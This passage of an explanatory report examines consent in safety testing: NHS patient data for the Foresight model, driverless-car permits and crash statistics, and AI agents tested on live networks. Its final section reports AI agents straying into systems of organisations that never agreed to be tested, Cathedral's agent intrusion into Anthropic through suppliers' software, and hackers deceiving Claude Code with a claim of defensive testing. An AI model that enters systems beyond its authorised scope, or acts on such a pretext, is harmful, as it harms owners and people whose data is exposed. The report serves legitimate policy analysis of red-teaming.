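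Privacy rules may not be the only reason for the long delay. According to medConfidential, other projects under the same agreement went to NHS England's independent advisory group after the dispute, and most had to improve their applications. Foresight's team never applied, and it isn't clear why. An application might have settled the matter sooner.

In February 2026 the government allowed wider use of the pandemic GP data. According to NHS England, approved studies can now use the records of people who have consented to take part. This doesn't cover a model trained on the records of 57 million people who were not asked for consent.

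The BMA supported expanding OpenSAFELY, a University of Oxford platform for analysing GP records, from Covid research to other subjects, as Pulse's *GPs instructed to make anonymised patient data available for research* reports. Researchers on that platform write their programs with dummy data, then send them to run on the real records, which they don't see. The BMA's support suggests that the doctors' bodies objected to Foresight more over permission and openness than over the use of records for research.

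### Consent, trust and re-identification

Patients tell doctors about abortions, addictions and suicidal thoughts because they expect the information to help with their care. The first privacy argument is that they should decide whether anyone uses it for another purpose, even a worthwhile one. People in England can opt out of having confidential information used for research and planning, but that choice generally doesn't apply once NHS England has de-identified the records. medConfidential argues in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) that this is a way around patients' wishes, and that researchers should use only the records of people who agree.

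Breaking a promise can also damage later research. Kamila Hawthorne, then chair of the RCGP, argued in Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* that a loss of patients' trust would undermine advances in AI. There is some evidence for this. More than a million people in England opted out of data sharing within a month in the summer of 2021, during a dispute over a plan to collect GP records. Distrustful patients may also tell their doctors less, which would make the records worse for testing and treatment.

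Removing names gives less protection than many people assume. Suppose a neighbour knows that a woman had twins in March 2019 and broke her hip two years later. Very few records will match both events, and if the neighbour finds hers, they can learn everything else in it. Michael Chapman, who oversaw Foresight's data for the NHS, conceded in remarks reported by DESIblitz that with such rich data nobody could be completely certain a person would stay anonymous.

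A model trained on the records may also expose them, because generative models sometimes reproduce parts of their training data. Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute, quoted in pharmaphorum's *AI trained on NHS data 'may predict ill health in advance'*, wanted models like Foresight to stay under strict NHS control for this kind of reason. Secure storage can also fail, and a patient can't replace a leaked medical history the way a bank can replace a stolen card number. The Guardian reported in March 2026 that confidential health records from UK Biobank, a research project with half a million volunteers, had been exposed online.

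These arguments are strongest against secret tests and against sending identifiable records to outside companies. They are weaker against a publicly announced test in a secure environment, and medConfidential says safety testing could take place there as long as only the findings left it. Requiring everyone's consent would also make safety testing less reliable. People who agree to take part in research often differ from those who don't, so a test limited to volunteers could miss a fault that mainly affects the others. Public notice, a real chance to opt out and independent review would address much of the privacy case without limiting the test to volunteers.

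### What substitute data leave out

Testers could avoid needing many of these permissions by de-identifying real records or generating synthetic data, which are invented records with statistical patterns like those of real ones. Both kinds of data are good for finding programming errors, but they can hide the faults that a safety test most needs to find.

Anonymising personal data affects rare cases first. A teenager with an unusual cancer in a small town is easy to recognise, so a careful data team may delete her record or replace her exact age and diagnosis with broad categories. Testers need those details, since an AI system trained on few similar patients is more likely to fail on her.

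De-identification can also make records neater than they are in practice. Doctors' notes contain abbreviations, contradictions and names in unexpected places, and many data sets therefore leave the notes out. Software that removes surnames may delete "Parkinson" from "Parkinson's disease". An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre pointed out that Foresight's data covered diagnoses and admissions but not clinical notes or test results. Tests on synthetic data can also miss technical faults. Synthetic scans would probably not have exposed the kidney-scan model's trouble with a new file format, because they would have copied the old one.

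De-identification also often leaves separate hospitals' data with no shared code for matching a patient's records. If one hospital sends a patient home and another admits her two days later, a tester has to connect the two records to learn that the first decision was wrong. A shared code would help the tester, but it would also make patients easier to identify by giving an intruder more information about each one.

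Synthetic data can greatly understate how often patients die or have complications. *The validity of synthetic clinical data* (Chen, Chun and colleagues, 2019) examined 1.2 million synthetic Massachusetts patients from Synthea, a widely used generator that builds records from medical rules and population statistics. Among the synthetic patients with chronic lung disease, 0.7% died within 30 days, against about 7% in the state's published figures. None of the synthetic patients had complications after a hip or knee replacement, while the real rate was about 3%, so a system meant to predict these complications would have had no cases to find.

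The study compared populations, not an AI system's scores on real and synthetic patients, and generators have improved since 2019. Generators that learn directly from real records can imitate those records more closely, but a closer imitation may also reveal more about the people in the records. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2022) found in *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day* that synthetic data either failed to stop attackers from inferring private information or lost much of its usefulness. Testers can answer some questions with substitutes, but they will usually need real records for at least the final checks before a pilot.

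### Article 59 of the EU AI Act

Article 59 of the EU's AI Act allows such tests under narrow conditions. Developers may reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose, but only inside a regulatory sandbox. The system must also serve a substantial public interest in one of five areas, which include public health, transport safety and public services. For example, a hospital could let a company test a cancer-detection model on scans taken for treatment.

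The conditions are strict. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the developer may use personal data only to meet the act's requirements for high-risk systems, and only if anonymous or synthetic data would not be enough. The data must stay in an isolated environment that only authorised people can access. The developer must watch for serious risks to the people concerned, stop if necessary, keep logs and delete the data afterwards. The authorities publish a short summary of the project.

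Article 59 also bars any use of the data in the sandbox that leads to "measures or decisions affecting the data subjects" (the people the data describe). This permits a silent trial but rules out a pilot in which the output influences the same patients' treatment. Outside a sandbox, such a pilot generally needs informed consent under Article 61.

The bar applies even when the effect would help the person. If a silent trial flags a tumour that a radiologist missed, calling the patient back would clearly be a decision that affects her, but few doctors would think it right to say nothing. Before the trial starts, a hospital would be wise to agree with the regulator on what to do in such a case and which other legal basis would allow it.

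The Digital Omnibus on AI left these conditions unchanged. This set of amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Article 59 can now also apply to AI in products such as cars and aircraft, once the separate laws on those products include the act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Omnibus also requires the European Commission to write rules on how data protection authorities take part in sandboxes. The EU's data protection bodies had asked for an explicit role, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. The amendments also widened permission to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, which could help testers check whether a system works less well for some ethnic groups.

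Article 59 does not apply in Great Britain, and a similar rule there might not have saved Foresight. The article does not override national laws that restrict data to specified purposes, and the GP records came with that kind of restriction.

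## How do driverless cars get onto public roads?

Pedestrians, unlike patients invited to join a clinical trial, can't opt out of sharing the street with a car under test. In the United States, each state decides on their behalf what a company must do before it removes the human driver. California requires a series of permits, which took the robotaxi company Cruise seven years to obtain, while Arizona requires little more than a written statement. Neither approach can establish in advance that a car will kill fewer people than human drivers do, because deaths are so rare per mile that a test fleet would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles to show it. Regulators therefore let companies onto the road in stages and rely on finding out quickly when something goes wrong.

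### California's permits

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates ride-hailing, decides whether it may carry passengers.

The California DMV's current rules date from April 2026. According to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test first with a safety driver, a person at the wheel who can take over, and then without one before it can apply for deployment, meaning commercial use. Each phase requires 50,000 test miles for a car and 500,000 for a heavy truck. The company must also write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its hardware, software and operations are safe.

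A company that wants to carry the public also needs permission from the CPUC. To join one of the CPUC's pilots, it must hold the matching DMV permit (CPUC, *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*). Rides in a pilot must be free. In November 2020 the commission created two more programmes that let companies charge fares, one for cars with a safety driver and one for cars without (CPUC, 2020).

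Cruise, which General Motors bought in 2016, went through the whole sequence:

| Date | Permission | What it allowed | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | DMV test permit | Testing with a safety driver | |
| October 2020 | DMV driverless test permit | Testing with nobody at the wheel | About 5 years |
| June 2021 | CPUC driverless pilot permit | Free rides without a driver | 8 months |
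| September 2021 | DMV deployment permit | Commercial use, at night and at low speed | 4 months |
| June 2022 | CPUC driverless deployment permit | Paid rides at night in part of San Francisco | 8 months |
| August 2023 | CPUC extension | Paid rides at any hour across the city | 14 months |

The June 2021 pilot permit was the first of its kind. CalChamber's *State OKs Pilot Program to Test Driverless Rides* (2021) quotes a commissioner who called it "a significant milestone".

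These dates don't show how long officials spent on Cruise's applications. For much of the first five years, Cruise's engineers were still making the car work. The state also had no rules for testing without a driver until April 2018, so Cruise could not have applied before then. The later gaps are better evidence of the delay caused by having two agencies. By June 2022, the DMV had allowed Cruise to operate commercially for eight months, but the company still could not charge passengers for driverless rides.

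The 2026 rules also give officials more ways to respond to a fault. A police officer who sees a driverless car run a red light has nobody to ticket. Since July 2026, according to the law blog Inside Global Tech, officers have been able to send the manufacturer a notice instead, and it has 72 hours to reply. The DMV can now limit a company's fleet size, speed or area without suspending its permit. Emergency services can order cars out of an area, and the company has two minutes to direct them to leave.

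The same rules opened California's roads to driverless trucks. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits to test them in August 2026, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed. A lawyer interviewed in FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* estimates that the state took between eight and 13 years to produce rules covering every class of vehicle, depending on where one starts counting. At least 26 other states have less prescriptive rules.

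### Arizona, New York and the UK

Arizona is one of the most permissive states. In 2015 its governor, Doug Ducey, ordered state agencies to support self-driving tests, and a company with a safety driver in the car needed no special permit. A second order, in March 2018, required operators of cars with nobody at the wheel to tell the state in writing that the cars met federal standards, could obey traffic law and would come to a safe stop if the system failed. Arizona did not require a set number of test miles or a separate permit for each phase.

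Waymo, the driverless car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and in San Francisco two years later. Phoenix probably came first partly because the rules there were lighter and partly because its streets are wide, dry and fairly empty.

New York law requires a licensed driver at the wheel, which rules out a driverless service. A company needs the state's approval even to test with a driver, and New York City requires a separate permit. Waymo received the city's first permit in August 2025, for up to eight cars with a specialist at the wheel. In February 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal to allow commercial driverless services outside the city. New York's restrictions prevent crashes caused by driverless cars, but they also keep anyone from learning how such cars handle Manhattan without a driver.

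The UK lets companies test on any public road without a permit as long as the car is roadworthy and insured and a safety driver can take control. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a national system for cars that drive themselves. The government will authorise each type of vehicle, and a named company will be responsible for how it drives. The act requires these cars to be as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which is a higher standard than the average driver. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, but it brought forward a permit scheme for pilot passenger services to spring 2026. A taxi-like pilot service also needs consent from the local authority that licenses taxis, so a council can block one in its area even if the car has national approval.

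No American agency has an equivalent national role. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for how vehicles are built, can order recalls and makes companies report crashes, but it does not license driverless services. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill to set national rules, but it failed in the Senate. Members have since introduced a successor, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, which would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case.

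### The Uber crash in Tempe

In December 2016 Uber began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco and refused to apply for a test permit. The California DMV cancelled the cars' registrations, and Uber took them to Arizona, where Governor Doug Ducey publicly welcomed them.

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal body that investigates crashes, found that the sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time, it discarded her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. They had also turned off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during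 self-driving and added a one-second delay before hard braking to avoid stopping for false alarms.

The safety driver should have made up for all this but was looking at a phone. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one and rarely checked whether its drivers were watching the road. Investigators blamed the driver's inattention first, then Uber's poor supervision and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

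A Californian permit might not have saved Herzberg. In 2018 the DMV required trained drivers, insurance and reports of failures, but it did not inspect the software. The kind of safety case California now requires would have been more useful, because Uber would have had to explain in writing how one person could stay alert through hours of uneventful driving.

Uber stopped its tests in every city immediately after the crash. Eight days later, Ducey suspended its permission to test in Arizona, though other companies could continue under the same rules. Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, after nine months, with two people in each car and at lower speeds. It never resumed testing in Arizona, and it sold the self-driving business two years later.

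### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

Cruise had every permit it needed when one of its driverless cars hit a woman in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver had hit her first and thrown her into the car's path. The Cruise car braked before hitting her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over, which dragged her about 20 feet and badly injured her.

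Cruise's staff met the DMV the next day. The DMV said that the staff showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that officials learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole recording. A law firm hired by the company later found that staff had tried to play it all, but that a poor internet connection had probably interrupted the video. It also found that nobody had told the officials what they were missing.

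On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. The CPUC also suspended Cruise's permits, and its *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* still lists one as suspended. NHTSA later fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports. In a separate criminal case, the company admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay $500,000.

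Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars and stopped even its supervised driving. About six months later, in May 2024, it resumed self-driving in Phoenix with safety drivers. It never resumed driverless operation, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

The permits gave California a quick way to remove the cars, which is a large part of their purpose. But the DMV took 22 days to use it, and for most of that time Cruise's driverless cars kept driving with the same fault. A staged system depends on the company's own account of each crash, since it holds the video and sensor data. A rule requiring companies to hand over complete crash recordings within a day or two would therefore probably protect people better than another 50,000 test miles.

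### How many miles would prove a car safe?

A driverless car could take a short driving test, as new drivers do. RAND, an American policy institute, pointed out in testimony that such a test shows only basic skills. It is a poor guide to how often the car will crash. The obvious alternative is to drive test cars in traffic until there is enough data for a convincing estimate of their crash rate.

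In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, worked out how far they would have to go. Human drivers in the United States had caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose a driverless car has a true rate of r deaths per mile. Its chance of driving n miles without a death is then about e^(−rn), which shrinks as the miles add up. To be 95% confident that the car is no worse than human drivers, testers need enough miles that a car as dangerous as a human driver would have only a 5% chance of getting through without a death:

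n = −ln(0.05) ÷ r = 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour covers 21.9 million miles a year, so this would take about 12.5 years.

That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. A single death, even one caused by another driver, raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. The test would also fail most cars that are twice as safe as a human driver, because such a car should be involved in about 1.5 deaths over 275 million miles and has only a 22% chance of having none. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring a death rate to within 20%, rather than showing that it lies below a limit, would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet.

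California requires far fewer miles, and the same 100 cars could finish its 50,000 in 20 hours. If nobody died, the company could be 95% confident only that its death rate was less than about 5,500 times the human rate. Cruise had driven more than two million miles in the state by June 2021. Even if nobody had died over that distance, its death rate could still have been up to about 137 times the human rate at the same confidence level. The required mileage can reveal that a car often makes mistakes, but it provides almost no evidence about the car's death rate.

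Injuries and ordinary crashes are much more common, so a test can measure their rates sooner. At the 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles that Kalra and Paddock used, the same formula gives about four million miles without an injury. A large pilot could drive that far, though no real fleet will do so without injuring anyone.

The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same, but companies often update their software. Strictly speaking, an update that changes how the car drives would restart the count. Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could prove its cars safe by test-driving them before release, and recommended rules that change as evidence accumulates. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* estimates that waiting for certainty could lead to hundreds of thousands of additional deaths over 30 years.

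### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars have driven about as far as the formula requires, but mostly after release. Waymo says they had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't work out how often their cars crash.

The best independent comparison of driverless cars with human drivers is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. The study reviewed every crash report that companies filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. Until June 2025, companies had to report even light scrapes, so the study counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. It found 64 such crashes involving driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles, then compared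 that rate with police records for human drivers in the same areas.

| Source | Waymo miles | Type of crash | Fewer than human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Serious enough to report to police | 68% | 60% to 75% |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Injury | 81% | 68% to 89% |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Injury | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 95% | 85% to 99% |

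If we treat the crash rate for human drivers as exact, we can calculate the intervals for Waymo's own figures from its counts of about 183 crashes with injuries and three with serious injuries or deaths.

Two groups with different methods and interests found these large differences. No such difference has been shown for deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles, but human drivers would have been in only about one over the same distance. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to judge. The results also vary by city. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 35% below in San Francisco and 3% above in Austin, where it had driven few miles.

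Much of the criticism concerns the human average, which includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A car can beat that average and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. Streetsblog USA (2026), which campaigns for safer streets, called the human bar "way too low" in its headline. Teoh and colleagues accept that crashing less often than humans doesn't by itself make a car safe, but they defend the average as a measure of how people really drive. The UK's standard of a careful and competent driver would be a harder test, but nobody can yet calculate it properly because no agency records how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

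Waymo's cars are also newer than most, with better brakes and sensors. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles tried to account for this. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), so the age of the cars explains little of the gap. The insurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo, so it is less independent than the IIHS one.

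A better objection is that a robotaxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to hurt, while every human-driven car has at least a driver. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined crashes of driverless cars from several companies. Someone was injured in 28% of them, against 66% of comparable human crashes. Among driverless cars with people inside, the figure rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. These figures measure the severity of crashes, not their frequency. Waymo answers that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off were also 82% rarer.

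The choice of baseline can matter even more. For San Francisco, Waymo assumes that human drivers would be in 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo adds an allowance for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars do most of their driving. Both adjustments are reasonable, but together they help produce a baseline five times as high. With the lower baseline, Waymo's cars still have about 76% fewer injury crashes in the city, instead of 90% fewer. The evidence that they injure fewer people on city streets is therefore strong, but the exact percentage is uncertain.

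Both comparisons leave out freeways. In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways after its cars had driven through construction zones, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports. The agency called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*), and Waymo paused freeway rides in every market. Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026) quotes a spokesperson describing the restriction as temporary. Hundreds of millions of good miles on city streets had not shown how the cars would handle roadworks at higher speeds. The ban is much narrower than Cruise's suspension, since Waymo can continue on the streets where its record is good.

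### What simulation can show beforehand

Companies also test their software in simulated traffic, where a crash hurts nobody and engineers can repeat a rare event thousands of times. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. At the human death rate, a car on real roads would be in a fatal crash only about once in 90 million miles.

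However, the method is biased because every case in the set is a human failure. The software gets many chances to do better than a human and few to make mistakes that a human wouldn't. A person who had just run someone over would be unlikely to pull over to the kerb with the victim under the car, so a library of past human crashes would probably not have contained that case, and Cruise's engineers would have had to think of it themselves.

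Uber's software fault would have been much easier to find. People cross roads away from crossings every day, and simulating a pedestrian with a bicycle could have revealed that the software kept losing track of her. After the crash, Uber replayed the car's sensor recordings through a newer version of the software, which began to brake more than four seconds before impact. But simulating the software would not have shown that the safety driver was looking at a phone, or that Cruise would fail to tell a regulator what its car had done.

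Engineers also can't work out a crash rate from simulation alone. Suppose a car fails in one of every 1,000 simulated roadworks. To turn that into crashes per mile, engineers need to know how often real cars meet roadworks, how much the layouts vary and what nearby drivers do when a driverless car hesitates. They can learn this only on real roads, at first with a safety driver watching.

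## Who must consent when an AI agent is tested on live computer systems?

A team that tests an AI agent on a live network needs consent from the owner of every system the agent might enter, because entering a computer without permission is generally a crime in the United States and the UK, even if the intruder means well and breaks nothing. No authority can give that consent on every owner's behalf, as a state can when it opens its roads to test cars. The team may also need consent from the company that made the underlying model, because terms of use often forbid the behaviour that safety testers try to provoke. If the model is unreleased, testers can't start until the company gives them access. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked two companies to withhold new models from British testers.

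### What the law forbids

The main American law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. It covers people who obtain information from a computer by intentionally accessing it without authorisation or by going beyond the access they have. The Supreme Court narrowed the second part in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer in Georgia had taken money to look up a number plate in a database he used for work. The court ruled that he had not exceeded his access, because he was entitled to open the database, whatever his reasons. By the same logic, someone who uses an ordinary account to make a chatbot break its own rules has probably not committed this offence, but a tester who sends an agent into a company's payroll system with a stolen password may well have.

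The act also lets owners sue, usually if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year. The cost of investigating an intrusion counts towards that sum, so an owner may be able to sue even if the intrusion damaged nothing.

Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and most software is copyrighted. A tester who bypasses a program's protection to examine its code could therefore break the law even on their own computer. Every three years the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions on the Copyright Office's advice, and good-faith security research has had one since 2015.

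In the UK, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to knowingly seek unauthorised access to a program or data. Access is authorised only if someone entitled to control it has agreed. A more serious offence covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer, including reckless ones. Parliament passed the act without a defence for research in the public interest. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at adding one.

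### Written scope and wandering agents

Companies often pay outsiders to attack their systems in a penetration test. A written agreement makes the attack lawful. It lists the computers the testers may enter, sets the dates, rules out some actions and names someone to call if a service fails. These limits are the scope of the test, and an attack outside them is as illegal as it would be without an agreement.

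The agreement works only if someone with the authority to approve the test signs it. In 2019 Iowa's court administration hired two testers from the security company Coalfire to try breaking into courthouses. Sheriff's deputies arrested them for burglary at the Dallas County courthouse because the county owned the building and had not agreed to the test. Prosecutors dropped the charges months later.

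The ownership of computer systems is even more tangled than that of courthouses. A company may rent its servers from a cloud provider, run its payroll on a second firm's software and let staff log in through a third. A human tester who finds a password for the payroll service can stop and ask who owns the service. An agent told to find a way in may use the password even though the payroll firm never agreed to be tested. PBS reported that in 2026 Anthropic's models entered the systems of three real organisations while pursuing a fictional target.

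Testers can reduce this risk by blocking every address outside the scope. This works less well when a permitted address belongs to a cloud service that holds many customers' data. Cutting the agent off from the internet is safer but makes the test less realistic.

If an agent strays into a system whose owner never consented to the test, it may be unclear whether anyone has committed a crime, because the main access offences depend on what a person intended or knew. A tester who sincerely believed that the agent would stay within its limits may have committed no offence. It is harder to predict how a court would treat someone who knew that the agent might stray and started it anyway.

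### ARTEMIS on a university network

A live test can work well when one institution controls the network and agrees to the test. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents look for security flaws in a large university's computer science networks of about 8,000 machines. One of the agents was the team's own system, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other models and a final stage checks their findings.

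The university's existing disclosure policy served as a safe harbour, which protects good-faith testers from legal action if they keep to stated conditions. The scope covered 12 sections of the network and excluded outside vendors and cloud providers. A researcher watched every agent session and could end it by stopping the program, shutting down its machine or cutting its connection, while the university's IT staff watched the network. No agent went outside the scope, and the university fixed every flaw before the results came out.

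Each professional received $2,000 and was asked to work for at least ten hours. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten. Each flaw earned between one and eight points for severity, plus points for how hard it was to find and exploit.

| Tester | Flaws reported | Share valid | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 | 1 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 | 2 |
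| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 55% | 53.2 | 7 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 | 11 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 | 13 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 | 14 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 | 15 |

The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals and cost $59 an hour to run, about the same as a professional. The $18-an-hour version came seventh, and almost half its reports were wrong. Three other agents found nothing, two of them because they refused the task.

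An artificial test would have missed much of the difference between the agents. On Cybench, a set of security exercises, ARTEMIS with GPT-5 solved 48.6% and the simpler CyAgent with the same model solved 45.9%. On the live network, ARTEMIS scored 53.2 and CyAgent scored 19.4. Each configuration had only one live run, so chance may explain some of the gap. But Lin and colleagues had expected ARTEMIS to help mainly with planning over long periods in a large, untidy network, which short exercises hardly test.

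The consent needed for the test also made it less realistic. IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked, so the results don't show whether ARTEMIS could get past an active defence. Ten hours is also short for a penetration test, which usually takes one or two weeks.

The scoring also put measurement in conflict with safety. Testers earned full credit for exploiting a flaw but lost points if they only confirmed that it existed. That makes sense for measuring what an agent can do, but an owner who only wants to fix the flaw would usually prefer the tester to stop before exploiting it.

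### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026 an invited test of Anthropic's internal systems ended in a dispute over what the company had allowed. Cathedral, a security startup founded months earlier by four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, said its AI agents had found ways into the systems in under 12 hours. The agents got in through other companies' software that Anthropic used for sales, personnel and IT, and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and staff messages about advanced models. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the test took place under Anthropic's disclosure programme, which lets outsiders look for flaws and report them.

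Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said it was limited and that Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations, source code or the trained models. It also said that Cathedral had spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the other companies' products. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off access the same day.

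The more serious charge was that Cathedral had not fully followed the programme's rules or disclosed everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to the absolute minimum, in line with good research practice. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Washington Post*'s reporting, includes both sides' statements. It also cites Alex Stamos, a security expert who read Cathedral's draft report at the newspaper's invitation. Stamos thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

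The rules Anthropic published in May 2026 help explain the disagreement. Testers may exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it exists, which resembles Cathedral's defence. But they must also avoid opening messages or data except by accident, and they may not keep what they find. Even a small sample of staff messages would seem to break that rule if the agents opened them on purpose, though Cathedral has a better case if the agents came across them while checking that a flaw was real. Only a full log of the agents' actions could show which happened, and neither company has published one.

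Anthropic can promise not to sue over a test, but it can't make that promise or consent on behalf of the suppliers whose software the agents exploited. Nobody has named those suppliers, so outsiders can't check whether they ran their own disclosure programmes.

Both accounts come from interested parties. Cathedral sells AI security tools and benefits from an alarming result, while Anthropic benefits from a mild one.

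### The owners' case for strict consent

Owners have reason to insist on agreement in advance because a test can cause an outage. Lin and colleagues warn that a large scan of a network can slow or stop important services, much as a deliberate attack would, and that some tests can alter or delete records. A hospital that knows a test is coming can exclude the systems that keep patients alive. Under Anthropic's rules, tools that generate heavy traffic are a form of disruption, and an agent running many tasks in parallel could easily count as such a tool.

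A test can also expose people who have no say in it. In the Cathedral case, the agents reached business contact details for some of Anthropic's customers and partners, and basic records of user accounts. None of those people had joined a bug-bounty programme. HackerOne, which runs such programmes for other organisations, says a clear statement authorising research may help distinguish a test from a data breach under some privacy laws. Without one, the system's owner may have to treat the tester as an intruder and tell everyone affected.

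Attackers can also pretend to be researchers. In November 2025 Anthropic said that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, and had told the model it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Good intentions are hard to verify even afterwards. When outsiders gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model through a supplier in 2026, they reportedly said they were just curious. The Next Web observed that intent is not a reliable safeguard with a tool that can build working attacks by itself.

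The risk that criminals will attack a system doesn't justify testing it without the owner's consent, because an outsider can't know which machine runs a ventilator or holds the only copy of a file. But it is a good reason for owners to agree to more tests, since an owner who refuses every test may avoid an outage now and learn about a flaw later, when a criminal exploits it.

### The model maker's permission

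These reasons matter less when researchers test a model through their own accounts and no other company's computers are involved. Someone who tries to make a chatbot give dangerous advice to an invented teenager can't shut down a hospital's network, though they may still break the terms of use.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined the policies of seven AI companies and found that they discouraged such research. It reported that researchers had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist whose tests showed its image generator copying protected images. Lawsuits were also a concern. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's testing of its model amounted to hacking.

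Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two promises to researchers who test their systems. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules on reporting flaws. The company could not be the only judge of good faith, so researchers could defend their conduct in court. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would not suspend these researchers' accounts. To keep this second promise, it could let universities or other trusted bodies decide who gets research access, with each body answerable for misuse by the people it approves, or it could run an appeals process that gives reasons and replies within a fixed time.

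Criminals would claim the same protection, which is a problem mainly for the technical promise. The legal promise applies only after someone has examined what the researcher did, and a person who used a flaw to steal would fail that examination. Under the technical promise, a company has to decide whether to block an account while the suspicious requests are still arriving. University approval would help there, but it would leave out independent researchers such as the artist.

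The evidence that researchers hold back out of fear is thin. Longpre et al. acknowledge that it comes largely from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, who had all chosen to do the research anyway. The sample would leave out anyone the rules deterred completely, so it could understate the problem as easily as exaggerate it.

A company that promises not to sue can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, and it can't consent on behalf of anyone else whose computer the agent enters.

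### What came of the proposal

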